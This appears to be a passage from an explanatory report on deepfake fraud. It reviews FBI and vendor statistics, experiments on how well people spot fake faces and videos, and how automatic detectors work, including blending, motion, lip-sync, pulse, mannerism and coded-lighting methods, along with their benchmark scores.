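### What the FBI's figures measure

The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with reported losses of $893,346,472. These figures are often quoted in discussions of deepfakes, but they cover any complaint that refers to AI. That includes complaints about cloned voices and messages written by chatbots, and could include complaints about bogus AI investment products. The FBI doesn't give a separate figure for video.

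| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,000 |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | $1,900 |
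| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |

The table shows selected crime types. Even the FBI's full breakdown totals only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, leaving out about 40% of the AI-related complaints.

Investment scams account for 71% of the $893 million. Harassment complaints outnumber romance complaints but account for less than a tenth of the money, so a ranking by losses would put harassment near the bottom regardless of how badly it hurts people.

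Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or business partner to obtain a payment, is the closest category to the Arup fraud. Of 24,768 such complaints, only 135 mentioned AI. For people who approve payments, ordinary email fraud is therefore still a much more common threat, at least among reported cases. A single AI fraud can cause a very large loss, though, and Arup lost nearly as much as all 135 American complainants together.

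The figures also leave out many losses, because many victims never file a complaint and others don't know that AI was involved. The FBI itself makes the second point about investment scams, where losses totaled $8.6 billion. Losses from deepfake video could therefore be above or below $893 million. The FBI did not record the AI label in earlier years, so its figures can't yet show a trend.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America study that tries to correct for under-reporting. The study estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion, about 7.1 times the FBI's figure. Its estimate for all online crime is also about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the AI estimate looks like the FBI's number multiplied by a general allowance for unreported crime, with the FBI's broad definition of AI unchanged.

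A few large cases can also distort annual totals. Lo (2024) reported that online fraud cases in Hong Kong rose by less than 1% year on year in the first five months of 2024, while losses rose by 37% to HK$2.2 billion. Losses from the Arup fraud and the HK$4 million case together equal about a third of that increase.

### Growth percentages from vendors

The most dramatic statistics tend to come from companies that sell protection against deepfakes. Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, writes that deepfake fraud in North America rose by 1,740% between 2022 and 2023. He doesn't give the starting number, so this could mean a rise from 5 cases to 92 or from 5,000 to 92,000.

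Vendors may also be counting failed attempts at fraud. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, reported a tenfold rise in deepfake cases in Hong Kong between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, according to Chen and Hu. But Hong Kong police received only three cases of deepfake fraud between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024. Both figures can be right if Sumsub counted attempts to fool identity checks, most of which would never reach the police. Its customers may also have changed over the year, or its software may have become better at spotting fakes.

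Figures from public bodies need the same care. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) reported that online mentions of deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups in Southeast Asia rose by more than 600% in the first half of 2024. This increase indicates growing interest and advertising, but it is weak evidence of the number of victims.

Claims can also become stronger as people repeat them. In the World Economic Forum interview, Greig said he had tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and "wasn't particularly convincing". Five months later, Colman wrote on the forum's website that free software could produce "convincing" video deepfakes in 45 minutes. He gave no source, so the matching number may be a coincidence. PYMNTS then repeated Colman's claim and attributed it to the World Economic Forum, although the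 forum had published the article as his own view.

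## What people can and cannot see for themselves

Arup's Rob Greig found his own deepfake unconvincing, but he knew it was fake. To test how well people can tell without knowing beforehand, researchers show volunteers a mix of real and fake faces and ask which are which. If half are fake, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with 53.2% for images and 57.3% for video. The margin of uncertainty around each figure included 50%, so the pooled results don't show that people do better than guessing.

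Accuracy on individual fakes can differ greatly from the average. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people recognised 71% of easy fake videos but only 25% of very difficult ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Still images

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants. Accuracy was 56.1%, slightly but reliably above chance, and people judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues removed fakes with obvious flaws, then asked 2,203 students to rate 100 real faces and 100 from StyleGAN2, a GAN released in 2020. The students did no better than chance, according to the University of Florida (2026), where the researchers work.

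Fakes from newer generators aren't always harder to spot. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, people who saw one picture at a time were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, 78% when they came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 89% when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Pictures from the two newer models often looked too polished, which people noticed without help, while StyleGAN2's flaws were small and local. The researchers used the pictures as the models produced them, but a forger can keep generating pictures until one looks ordinary, so real forgeries are probably harder to spot than these figures suggest.

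### Recorded video

Movement gives viewers more clues than a still image does. In a second experiment by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, 1,901 people correctly judged whether talking videos were real or fake about two-thirds of the time. The latest generators have reduced that advantage.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. Seven video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, made the fakes. Over 232 sessions, viewers caught 52.6% of them. Viewers in the same study caught more of the fakes from two other recent collections, 69.8% from DeepSpeak and 74.5% from Celeb-DF++.

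The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, slightly overstates the finding. Viewers wrongly flagged 24% of the genuine clips and were about twice as likely to flag a fake, whereas someone guessing would flag both equally often. The commercial generators also worked only from a written description, so their clips had to look real but didn't have to look like a particular person.

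*BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) tested deepfakes of real people who had consented. Fifty-one raters, all fluent in the language spoken, watched 1,036 webcam clips, including fakes from 11 tools. Depending on the tool, they judged 37% to 50% of face swaps, 38% to 44% of lip-sync deepfakes and 11% to 48% of portrait animations to be real. Some of these rates come from only about 20 clips. Among the portrait animation tools, PersonaLive had the lowest rate and Avatar Forcing the highest, and both are designed for live use.

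The soundtrack also mattered. When the speech was synthetic, raters accepted 38% of clips from KeySync and 27% from LatentSync, two lip-sync tools. When the speech was authentic, they accepted 63% and 67%, although the researchers tested only 30 such clips from each tool. A natural-sounding voice may therefore make people less critical of mouth movements.

Two other experiments used older collections or home recordings. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested 110 people on clips from FakeAVCeleb and DFDC. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested 100 people on DF40, a standard collection, and another 100 on phone videos of everyday activities at home.

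| Experiment | People | Fakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | 232 sessions | Fully generated speakers | 64% |
| Segna and colleagues | 51 | Webcam clips, mostly from recent tools | 75% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | 110 | FakeAVCeleb | 63% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | 110 | DFDC | 60% |
| Postiglione and colleagues | 100 | DF40 | 74% |
| Postiglione and colleagues | 100 | Face swaps in home videos | 78% |

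Each of the first two accuracy figures is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine clips recognised, so it can be compared with the others.

Viewers' confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are right. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports that 195 people were right about 79% of genuine videos and 72% of deepfakes, but felt equally sure of both. Hashmi and colleagues' participants overestimated their accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points. In the experiments by Postiglione and colleagues, 17% to 19% of judgements were confident but wrong, and people's usual mistake was to accept a fake as genuine.

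All these participants knew that some of the videos might be fake. In a 2023 study, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers showed people clips of Tom Cruise without telling them that any might be fake. Of those who saw only genuine clips, 34% noticed something unusual, compared with 33% of those whose clips included a deepfake. People watching the news or joining a meeting may therefore be worse at spotting fakes than laboratory figures suggest.

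### Live calls

There is much less evidence on live calls. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested actions that might expose a live face swap, but with only six volunteers and two tools. Lyu, who researches detection, writes in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026) that fakes in low-resolution video calls now reliably fool non-experts. This is an informed opinion, but he cites no experiment.

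Recorded clips from live tools are the nearest substitute for real calls. Segna and colleagues' raters accepted 8 of 19 clips from Deep-Live-Cam, a face-swap program for webcams. A real call could be easier to judge, because the caller has to respond and can't discard a bad take, or harder, because the other person usually isn't expecting a fake and may be under pressure.

The size of the picture probably matters too. Wu and colleagues asked 30 people to rate silent videos from four collections, and an older set of face swaps scored surprisingly well. They attribute this to the genuine backgrounds and the small area the faces occupied, since flaws are easier to see in a close-up. Enlarging the caller's window may therefore make a fake slightly easier to spot.

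### The signs people learn to look for

| Sign | Why older fakes had it | Whether it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or odd blinks | Generators learned largely from photographs, in which few people have their eyes closed | Mostly gone, because newer systems copy blinks from a video or learn them with other movements |
| Malformed teeth | Teeth are many similar shapes, and a photograph of a closed mouth shows none of them | Rare in the newest still images, but video generators may still invent the wrong teeth |
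| Blurred or shifting edges | The software pasted a synthetic face into a real frame | Possible in face swaps and lip-sync deepfakes, less so when a generator draws the whole frame |
| Mismatched lighting | The face and the scene came from different pictures | Uncommon |
| Lips out of time with the sound | The software matched speech to mouth shapes only loosely | Still present in weak fakes, but the best systems match very closely |
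| A face that breaks when a hand crosses it | The software lost track of the face or drew it over the hand | Live software now copes with some gestures |

Guo and colleagues' inspection of 500 fake still images shows how quickly such signs go out of date. Teeth were wrong in between 21% and 50% of the pictures from two of the GANs, but in none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. More than half of the GAN pictures with glasses had mismatched frames or lenses, a flaw also absent from the newer models. Unnatural lighting was a poor sign even for the older models, as it affected no more than 20% of any model's pictures. The newer models still produced some visible signs. Blurring around the head was common in Stable Diffusion 3.5 but absent from GPT-5, and more than half of the pictures from both had an idealised look that the annotators didn't find in the GAN pictures.

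Lyu says that flicker, warping and distortions around the eyes and jawline have disappeared from fake video because newer models keep a face consistent from one frame to the next. Developers look for the same flaws that defenders do. *Avatar V* (2026), a technical report from the avatar company HeyGen, describes annotators who flag deformed teeth, uneven blinking and glitches where something covers the face. The company uses these examples to clean its training data and build automatic filters, so a flaw that becomes well known is unlikely to last.

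Fake video can now score higher than real footage on lip timing. Avatar V scored 8.97 on SyncNet, which measures how well lips match speech, compared with 7.93 for the real recordings. VASA-1 also outscored real footage in 2024. A poor connection can put a genuine caller's lips out of time, and compression can blur the edges of a real face. A visible flaw is therefore a reason to investigate, but neither its presence nor its absence proves whether a video is fake.

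People may not rely much on such details anyway. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites evidence that people detect fakes by taking in the whole face, since they do worse when the face is upside down or partly hidden.

### What training adds

Training helps, but usually not much. Diel and colleagues found that people averaged 65.1% accuracy in experiments that gave them feedback, help from AI or versions of the fakes with exaggerated flaws. For still faces, Stockner and colleagues found an average of 62.2%.

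Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after each video, then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on one collection of videos and 8.6 on the other. These gains are small given that participants had already seen the answers, and some of the improvement may come from remembering particular clips. Participants also changed between 28% and 33% of their judgements, sometimes from right to wrong.

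Guo and colleagues tested people on new pictures, which is a better measure of learning. Some participants watched a five-minute video about flaws in general and answered ten practice questions. Their accuracy on single StyleGAN2 pictures rose from 57% to 68%, but it barely changed for GPT-5 and fell from 88% to 81% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Others had a shorter lesson about the one generator they would face, and their accuracy on GPT-5 rose from 82% to 94%. When 342 participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly. Outside an experiment, though, viewers rarely know which generator they will face.

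Natural ability also varies. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that 283 people with exceptional face-recognition skills were better at spotting synthetic faces than 381 others. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that skill with faces doesn't carry over to voices, so an employer shouldn't assume that people with exceptional face-recognition skills are also good at spotting cloned voices.

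### Faces people know

Evidence is mixed on whether knowing a face helps people spot a deepfake of it. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, lists familiarity among the factors that affect detection. In the Tom Cruise study, people who were more familiar with the actor were no more likely to pick out the deepfake, even after a warning. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports a similar failure with still pictures of celebrities.

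Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, showed 24 people silent clips, including older deepfakes. Participants accepted 27% of the deepfakes as real, and 32% of those that showed well-known public figures, but they recognised human look-alikes 95% of the time. People are apparently good at noticing when a face belongs to someone else, which doesn't help them with deepfakes that reproduce the real person's face.

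The researchers also recorded brain activity and eye movements, in case people registered the fakes without realising it. Neither differed significantly between real and fake clips. Brain activity did differ for look-alikes, so the method could detect some differences, but a study with so few people could miss a small effect.

These experiments used celebrities, so they don't show whether a spouse or close colleague would notice that someone's mannerisms were wrong. It is plausible that they would when the movements come from another person.

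### What looking is still good for

A quick look still catches poor fakes. Segna and colleagues' raters, for example, rejected 89% of PersonaLive's clips. It works better when several people look separately. Postiglione and colleagues had about six ratings for each video. When they combined these and gave more weight to the more accurate raters, accuracy rose from 74% to 89% on DF40 and from 78% to 93% on the home videos. A newsroom could similarly ask several staff to judge a clip separately before they discuss it.

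Viewers can also look beyond the face. In scenes with several people, participants in *Seeing Through Deepfakes* (2025) noticed gazes that didn't fit together and faces that didn't move with their bodies. The setting may also not match the time of day or the place where the speaker claims to be. These details can be wrong even when the skin and teeth look real, although a careful forger can get them right.

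The request is often the best clue. In the fake John Lee video, the clue was the promised investment return. The Arup employee also became suspicious on reading the first message, before seeing any video.

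## What automatic detectors look for

Software can measure differences in a video that are too faint or brief for a viewer to notice. Most detectors find the face in each frame, crop the picture around it and pass the crop to a neural network, which returns a score. They differ mainly in the evidence their developers train the network to use. That choice determines how much footage a detector needs and which fakes it is likely to miss.

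| Family | What it examines | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Blending traces | Mismatches between a face and its surroundings | A single frame |
| Motion | Changes from one frame to the next | A few consecutive frames |
| Lips and sound | Mouth movements, sometimes compared with the soundtrack | About a second of video with the mouth visible |
| Adapted pretrained models | Any difference between the real and fake pictures used in training | A single frame |
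| Pulse | Rhythmic colour changes in the skin | Several seconds of steady, clear video |
| Mannerisms | Combinations of movements typical of one person | Hours of genuine footage of that person |
| Planted signals | A code in the lighting | Control of the lights before filming starts |

### Blending traces

A network trained on fakes from a few known tools tends to learn the quirks of those tools and miss fakes from others. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, avoided the problem by training a detector without any deepfakes. Earlier researchers had imitated the seam in a face swap by pasting one person's face onto another's photograph. Two people rarely match well, so some of the joins were obvious, and a network can learn to find obvious joins without learning to find subtle ones. Shiohara and Yamasaki pasted each face onto itself instead:

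1. The software makes two copies of a genuine photograph and slightly changes the colour, brightness or sharpness of one of them.
2. It resizes one copy and shifts it a little, so that the two faces no longer line up exactly.
3. It draws a mask around the face, then distorts and softens the edge of the mask.
4. It blends the face from the shifted copy into the other copy.

The last step uses the same blending formula as a real face swap, except that both faces come from the same photograph. In half of the examples, the software also weakens the mask so that the pasted face is partly transparent, which makes the join harder to find.

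The network learns to label the blended picture fake and the unshifted copy real. That copy may also have altered colours, so the network has to find parts of a picture that don't match, rather than just recognise that a photograph has been edited. Which kind of mismatch is most useful depends on the fakes. When the researchers left out the changes to colour and sharpness, the detector's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.71 on one collection of deepfakes but rose slightly on another.

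Compression can erase the traces that detectors look for. In *Lips Don't Lie*, Haliassos, Vougioukas and colleagues (2020) tested Face X-ray, an earlier detector of blending, on videos at five levels of compression absent from its training data. Its average AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.552, barely better than guessing. Shiohara and Yamasaki included compressed pictures in their training, which should help, but training cannot restore detail that compression has removed.

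A more basic objection is that a generator that draws the whole frame need not leave a seam. Shiohara and Yamasaki acknowledge this, and their detector reached an AUC of only 0.69 on faces that a GAN had generated in full. Wu and colleagues later tested 17 existing detectors on fakes from the eight portrait animation tools in FairTalking-Bench, and this detector surprisingly came first, although it still made many mistakes. They suggest that its varied training examples keep it from relying on the quirks of particular tools. Another possible explanation is that some of these fakes do contain a seam. *Talk Like You*, for instance, describes a system that animates a cropped face and then stitches it back into the original frame, as LivePortrait can.

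### Motion from frame to frame

Older fakes often flickered because the software made each frame separately, and small details, such as the shade of a cheek, came out slightly differently each time. A detector that scores each frame separately can't pick up this flicker.

A network that is given several frames at once may still not use the motion between them. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *AltFreezing for More General Video Face Forgery Detection*, found that a network trained on video tends to rely on flaws within single frames, which are easier to learn. Once those flaws are enough to separate the real and fake training videos, further training does little to teach the network about movement.

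AltFreezing is a training method that divides a detector network's filters into two groups. Spatial filters compare neighbouring pixels within a frame, while temporal filters compare the same position in successive frames. The training program holds one group fixed while it adjusts the other, then switches. It keeps the spatial filters fixed more of the time, so the network has to improve by learning from motion.

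Wang and colleagues also made artificial fakes that each contain only one kind of flaw. They created faults in the motion by dropping or repeating frames in a genuine clip. They created seams by blending part of one genuine clip into another, and kept the mask in the same place throughout so that the seam wouldn't flicker.

Training the network to treat dropped and repeated frames as signs of forgery may cause it to flag genuine video calls as fake, because they also lose and repeat frames when the connection is poor. Anyone who plans to use a motion detector on calls should first test it on genuine calls with bad connections.

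Networks that process video also need a lot of computing power. *TALL* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses an ordinary image network instead. The software takes four consecutive frames, covers the same small square in each, shrinks them and arranges them in a two-by-two grid, which the network processes as a single picture. The network works through overlapping windows, some of which cross the border between two frames, so it can compare them. In the researchers' comparison, this took about 48 billion calculations, while a video network called ViViT took 628 billion and scored lower on unfamiliar fakes.

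To make this saving, TALL shrinks each frame to a quarter of its area, which removes fine detail. Each group of four frames covers only about 0.16 seconds of ordinary video, so although TALL examines several groups from each video, none is long enough to reveal an odd rhythm in the way someone nods.

Software that generates many frames together is the main threat to detectors that rely on motion. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the few such generators then available were already hard for these detectors to catch, though the generated videos still had flaws within individual frames. They therefore trained one network, AltFreezing, to find flaws both within and between frames. The approach still works fairly well, as AltFreezing came second in Wu and colleagues' test of existing detectors, but generators that process frames in groups are now common and flicker is a weaker clue than it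 was.

### Lips and sound

Haliassos and colleagues developed LipForensics, a detector that examines the mouth without using the soundtrack. They had noticed that fake mouths often fail to close fully on certain sounds. The speed of the mouth's movement can also vary unnaturally, and the teeth may change shape from one frame to the next even when nobody is speaking. Lip-sync software and face swaps both have to alter the mouth, so the researchers expected such errors to appear in fakes from many tools.

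To build one detector, researchers first trained a network to lip-read, using more than 500,000 clips in which hundreds of people spoke single words. Many words look alike on the lips, so the network had to learn fine details of how the lips, teeth and tongue move. The researchers then kept the part of the network that describes each frame unchanged and used real and fake videos to train only the part that follows changes over time. When they trained the whole network on these videos instead, it did worse on unfamiliar fakes, probably because it learned the quirks of particular tools.

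LipForensics examines 25 frames at a time, or about one second of video. Mouth movements remain visible after compression removes skin texture, and LipForensics kept an average AUC of 0.956 in the test that Face X-ray failed. It can't judge a still picture, and Haliassos and colleagues say it would probably miss a fake in which something covers the mouth or the forger left the mouth unaltered.

*Exposing Lip-syncing Deepfakes from Mouth Inconsistencies* (Datta, Jia and Lyu, 2024) describes LIPINC, a detector that also examines only the picture. It looks for inconsistencies in the mouth both between neighbouring frames and across the whole video, so it can use evidence that a one-second window would miss.

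LipFD, which Liu, She and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Lips Are Lying*, does use the sound. They reasoned that lip-sync software fits the mouth to the sound at each moment but does not account for the longer rhythm of speech and the way the head moves with it. Their program places a series of frames alongside a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. In a genuine video, the higher frequencies strengthen as the person begins to talk and then fade. In one of the fakes they show, the high frequencies are strong while the mouth is still, and then the mouth suddenly opens when the sound is weakest.

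One part of LipFD looks for such contradictions across the whole series. Another examines three crops of each frame, of the head, the face and the lips, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. The head matters because people move it in time with their speech, and software that edits only the mouth leaves the head moving in time with the original words.

This approach can wrongly flag genuine video. People speak in different ways, so a single model of how lips match sound may flag someone who speaks unusually. A genuine interview with a dubbed soundtrack would also fail the test, even though nobody had altered the picture.

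Newer generators are the larger problem. Liu and colleagues trained LipFD on Wav2Lip, which changes only the mouth, while systems such as VASA-1 generate the lips, expression and head pose together from the audio. LipFD was designed to detect a lack of coordination, but these newer systems supply much of it. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, LipForensics did only slightly better than guessing on modern talking-head videos, and LipFD did slightly worse.

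### Large pretrained models

The detectors described so far look for particular errors that their designers expect in fakes. An increasingly common alternative is to take a large vision model already trained on a broad range of pictures and adapt it to separate real from fake. A popular choice is CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, say that adapted models of this kind now lead the field.

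Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, studied why simpler detectors fail on new fakes. They trained an ordinary image network and tracked its errors on genuine and fake pictures separately. The error on fakes fell almost at once, while the error on genuine pictures stayed about 100 times as large. The fakes came from a handful of tools and resembled one another, but the genuine pictures varied widely. The network had in effect learned to recognise those particular fakes and call everything else real, including fakes from tools it had not seen.

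Starting with CLIP doesn't solve this by itself, because ordinary training can overwrite the model's general knowledge with the same narrow rule. Yan and colleagues' method, Effort, protects most of that knowledge. Each layer that it adapts contains a grid of numbers, *W*, which transforms the information passing through. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites the grid as a sum of simple patterns, ranked by strength:

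*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + σₙ*u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ

Each σ is the strength of one pattern, and the vectors *u* and *v* describe its direction. The directions are all at right angles, so a change to one pattern doesn't disturb the rest. Effort trains only the weakest patterns and keeps the strongest fixed, because the strongest hold most of what the model has learned about the content of pictures. Two penalties during training keep the directions at right angles and stop the total strength from changing.

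The adapted model can still recognize what a picture shows while it checks for signs of forgery. Yan and colleagues think this matters because fakes imitate real things, so it is useful to compare a fake dog with real dogs, or a fake face with real faces. On FairTalking-Bench, Effort did better than two other detectors built on CLIP but worse than AltFreezing and the detector trained on self-blended images. Effort judges individual pictures, so it can't use motion.

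When a detector learns from examples instead of a theory, nobody specifies the signal, and it may learn to use a poor one. In *TalkingHeadBench*, Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) made heat maps of the areas that influenced the decisions of several detectors, not all of them based on pretrained models. As the fakes improved, the detectors tended to rely less on the face and more on the background. This may work well in a test if the generators also distort backgrounds, but it is a weak basis for judging a caller who has blurred or replaced the background. Wu and colleagues found that detectors also seemed to rely partly on differences between the people in the real and fake videos.

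General knowledge doesn't keep a detector up to date either. Miyachi and Uys argue that a detector starts to lose accuracy as soon as its developers stop training it, because new generators keep appearing. Their company, BitMind, runs a competition in which some participants supply new synthetic media and others submit detectors, and it builds its product from the results. When they tested successive versions of the detector on videos from generators that the oldest version had not seen in training, the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.936. The company has an interest in showing that customers need constant updates, but the result fits Yan and colleagues' finding that a detector is weakest on whatever its training left out.

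### The pulse in a face

Every heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras* explains that blood flow alters how much light the skin absorbs and reflects, and that an ordinary camera can record the change although most people can't see it. Measuring the pulse this way is called remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG. The simplest version averages the colour of a patch of skin in each frame and searches for a steady rhythm across the frames. At 72 beats a minute and 25 frames a second, the pattern repeats about every 21 frames.

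Early on, it was reasonable to expect that deepfakes would not preserve a person's pulse, because developers train generators to make pictures that look right, which gives the generators no obvious reason to preserve a rhythm that viewers can't see. *FakeCatcher* (2019) was an early detector based on this idea. According to *A Review of Image Processing Techniques for Deepfakes*, its premise was that fakes preserve biological signals poorly, both across the face and over time. *Exposing Deepfake with Pixel-wise AR and PPG Correlation from Faint Signals* (2021) went further, stating that deepfake networks could not reproduce heart-rate signals accurately.

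Deepfakes can no longer be assumed to lack a pulse. Fraunhofer HHI's *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025) announced the German institute's finding that high-quality deepfakes can have a detectable heartbeat. The security writer Bruce Schneier, relaying the finding, noted that the pulse comes from the driving video (Schneier, 2025, *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race*). Software that copies very small changes in an actor's face can evidently also copy the colour changes caused by the pulse, even if nobody intends it to.

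The 2025 discovery that a deepfake can inherit a heartbeat from its driving video means that a pulse doesn't prove a video is genuine. The finding doesn't show that portraits animated only from sound have a pulse, because they have no driving video. Lip-sync deepfakes should contain the target's real pulse, because the skin outside the mouth region is authentic. A simple pulse test would therefore have been a poor defence against them even before 2025.

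The researchers suggest that detectors should examine how blood flow varies between regions of the face, because a fake might copy the overall pulse but get this distribution wrong. This is close to FakeCatcher's original premise, which concerned the pattern across the face as well as the presence of a pulse. Schneier expects generators to start imitating the distribution too.

A missing pulse is also weak evidence that a video is fake. The colour changes are so small that head movement, poor light or compression can hide them in genuine footage. Pulse tests are better suited to detecting a photograph or a mask in front of a camera, because neither has blood flow. However, according to the anti-spoofing survey, a good recording of a real person replayed on a screen can carry that person's pulse.

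### One person's mannerisms

A detector that protects only one person can check whether the speaker moves like that person. In 2019, Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind DeepSpeak, and his colleagues built detectors of this kind for several American politicians, including Barack Obama and Donald Trump. They were worried about fakes that combine one person's face with movements from another person or from software.

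One detector tracked 20 measurements in each frame, such as the raising of an eyebrow, the tilt of the head and the distance between the lips. It then calculated how strongly each pair of measurements rose and fell together over a ten-second clip. One speaker may raise the eyebrows when tilting the head back, for example, while another does so when looking down. The 20 measurements form 190 pairs, so each clip became a list of 190 numbers.

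The researchers trained each model mainly on genuine footage of its subject. The model learned the range of combinations the person normally produces and flagged anything outside that range as suspicious. It needed no examples from any particular generator, which is important because new generators appear so often. *Detection of Manipulated Face Videos over Social Networks* classes such models as soft biometrics, a term for traits that help to recognise people but identify them less reliably than a fingerprint does.

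A fake video of Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared in March 2022. Farid and Matyáš Boháček then built a model of him from several hours of genuine video. They added gestures and vocal features, for a total of 40 measurements and 780 pairs of measurements. A forger who copies the face well may still get the hands wrong, or how they move with the voice.

The method suits presidents better than private individuals, because few people have hours of suitable footage. Mannerisms also change with the setting. A person moves differently when reading a prepared statement to a camera than in a relaxed interview, so a model trained on one may wrongly flag real footage of the other as fake.

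Generators that imitate personal habits are a more direct challenge. *Talk Like You*, from October 2026, describes a system that uses a four-second (100-frame) reference video to copy the way a person moves their lips. Its developers first trained it on 380 speakers, giving each a separate code so that it learned to distinguish their habits. They then trained it on a much larger collection, where it had to extract a speaker's habits from a video.

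The researchers measured the results by recording how far the mouth opened, widened and pursed in each frame and comparing the distribution of these values in the fake and the reference. The comparison needs at least 20 seconds of video because a single mouth shape depends mainly on the word being spoken. In a small study, viewers rated the system's imitation of habits at 4.6 out of 5 and the best competing method's at 3.3.

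This weakens the assumption behind person-specific models but does not yet defeat the models themselves. The new system covers only the mouth, whereas Farid's models depend on how the mouth moves with the eyebrows, the head and, in Zelenskyy's case, the hands and voice. Its developers also did not test the videos against a detector. But they aim to add eye movements and head pose next, and the public figures these models protect also have the most footage to copy. A person-specific model therefore needs regular tests against the newest imitation systems, like any other detector.

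The same experiments showed that existing generators produce characteristic lip movements. Sonic purses the lips strongly, Hallo2 opens the mouth wide, and FLOAT and Ditto make small movements. A detector could in principle learn to recognise these patterns, but they would be an unreliable clue, because the new system can imitate another generator's patterns as easily as a person's.

### Signals planted at the scene

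All the methods above look for mistakes, so they become less effective as generators improve. The organisers of a speech or press conference can instead add a signal to the scene before anyone films it. In 2025, researchers at Cornell University described noise-coded illumination, which adds this signal through the lighting.

A lamp or screen at the event flickers very slightly according to a secret code. The changes look like ordinary noise, so the audience doesn't notice them, but every camera in the room records them. The organisers don't need to control those cameras or ask the people filming to install anything. For a scene that stays still, the brightness of one pixel at time *t* is roughly:

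*y*(*t*) = *A* + *L* × (1 + *c*(*t*))

Here *A* is the light from all other sources, *L* is the light that reaches the pixel from the coded lamp, and *c*(*t*) is the code, a series of small positive and negative values that average zero. To check a video, someone who knows the code multiplies each frame's brightness by the matching value and averages the results over time. The constant parts cancel out, which leaves:

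average of *y* × *c* = *L* × average of *c*²

The average of *c*² is known, so the checker can work out *L* for every pixel. Together these values form a rough picture of the scene as the coded lamp alone would have lit it. If a forger has replaced the speaker's face, the face in this picture will be missing or won't match the one in the video. The code also changes over time, so cutting or rearranging the video disrupts the code's sequence.

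A forger who knows about the system but not the code has to make both a convincing video and a hidden picture that matches it. That is much harder than making the video alone, and having a better face generator doesn't give the forger the code. But the organisers have to keep the code secret while letting someone trustworthy check disputed recordings.

Bright daylight weakens the signal because the lamp then provides only a small share of the light. Heavy compression can remove the slight changes in brightness that the method relies on. A moving speaker also makes the calculation harder, because movement changes the brightness of pixels in ways unrelated to the code.

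Coded lighting protects only footage shot where someone prepared the lights in advance. A forger can set a fake speech in a politician's car or kitchen, where nobody would expect a code. The method can help show whether someone altered footage of a press conference, but it could not have helped the employee at Arup, who had no reason to expect coded lighting in a colleague's office.

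## Testing a detector and reading its score

A detector that separates nearly all the real and fake videos in one test may do no better than guessing in another. The result depends on which generators made the fakes, who appears in the real videos and how much detail the files have lost. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test.

### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

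FairTalking-Bench contains 2,964 genuine videos and 23,712 fakes. Wu and colleagues first ran 17 published detectors on its test portion without training them further. Twelve of the 17 had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of older forgeries.

Fifteen of the 17 detectors had an AUC below 0.72. The detector trained on self-blended images scored highest, at 0.81, followed by AltFreezing at 0.77. The lip-based detectors LipForensics and LipFD scored 0.60 and 0.47. A detector's size did not predict its score: the top detector has about 18 million parameters, while Forensics Adapter, which is built on CLIP, has 435 million and scored 0.60.

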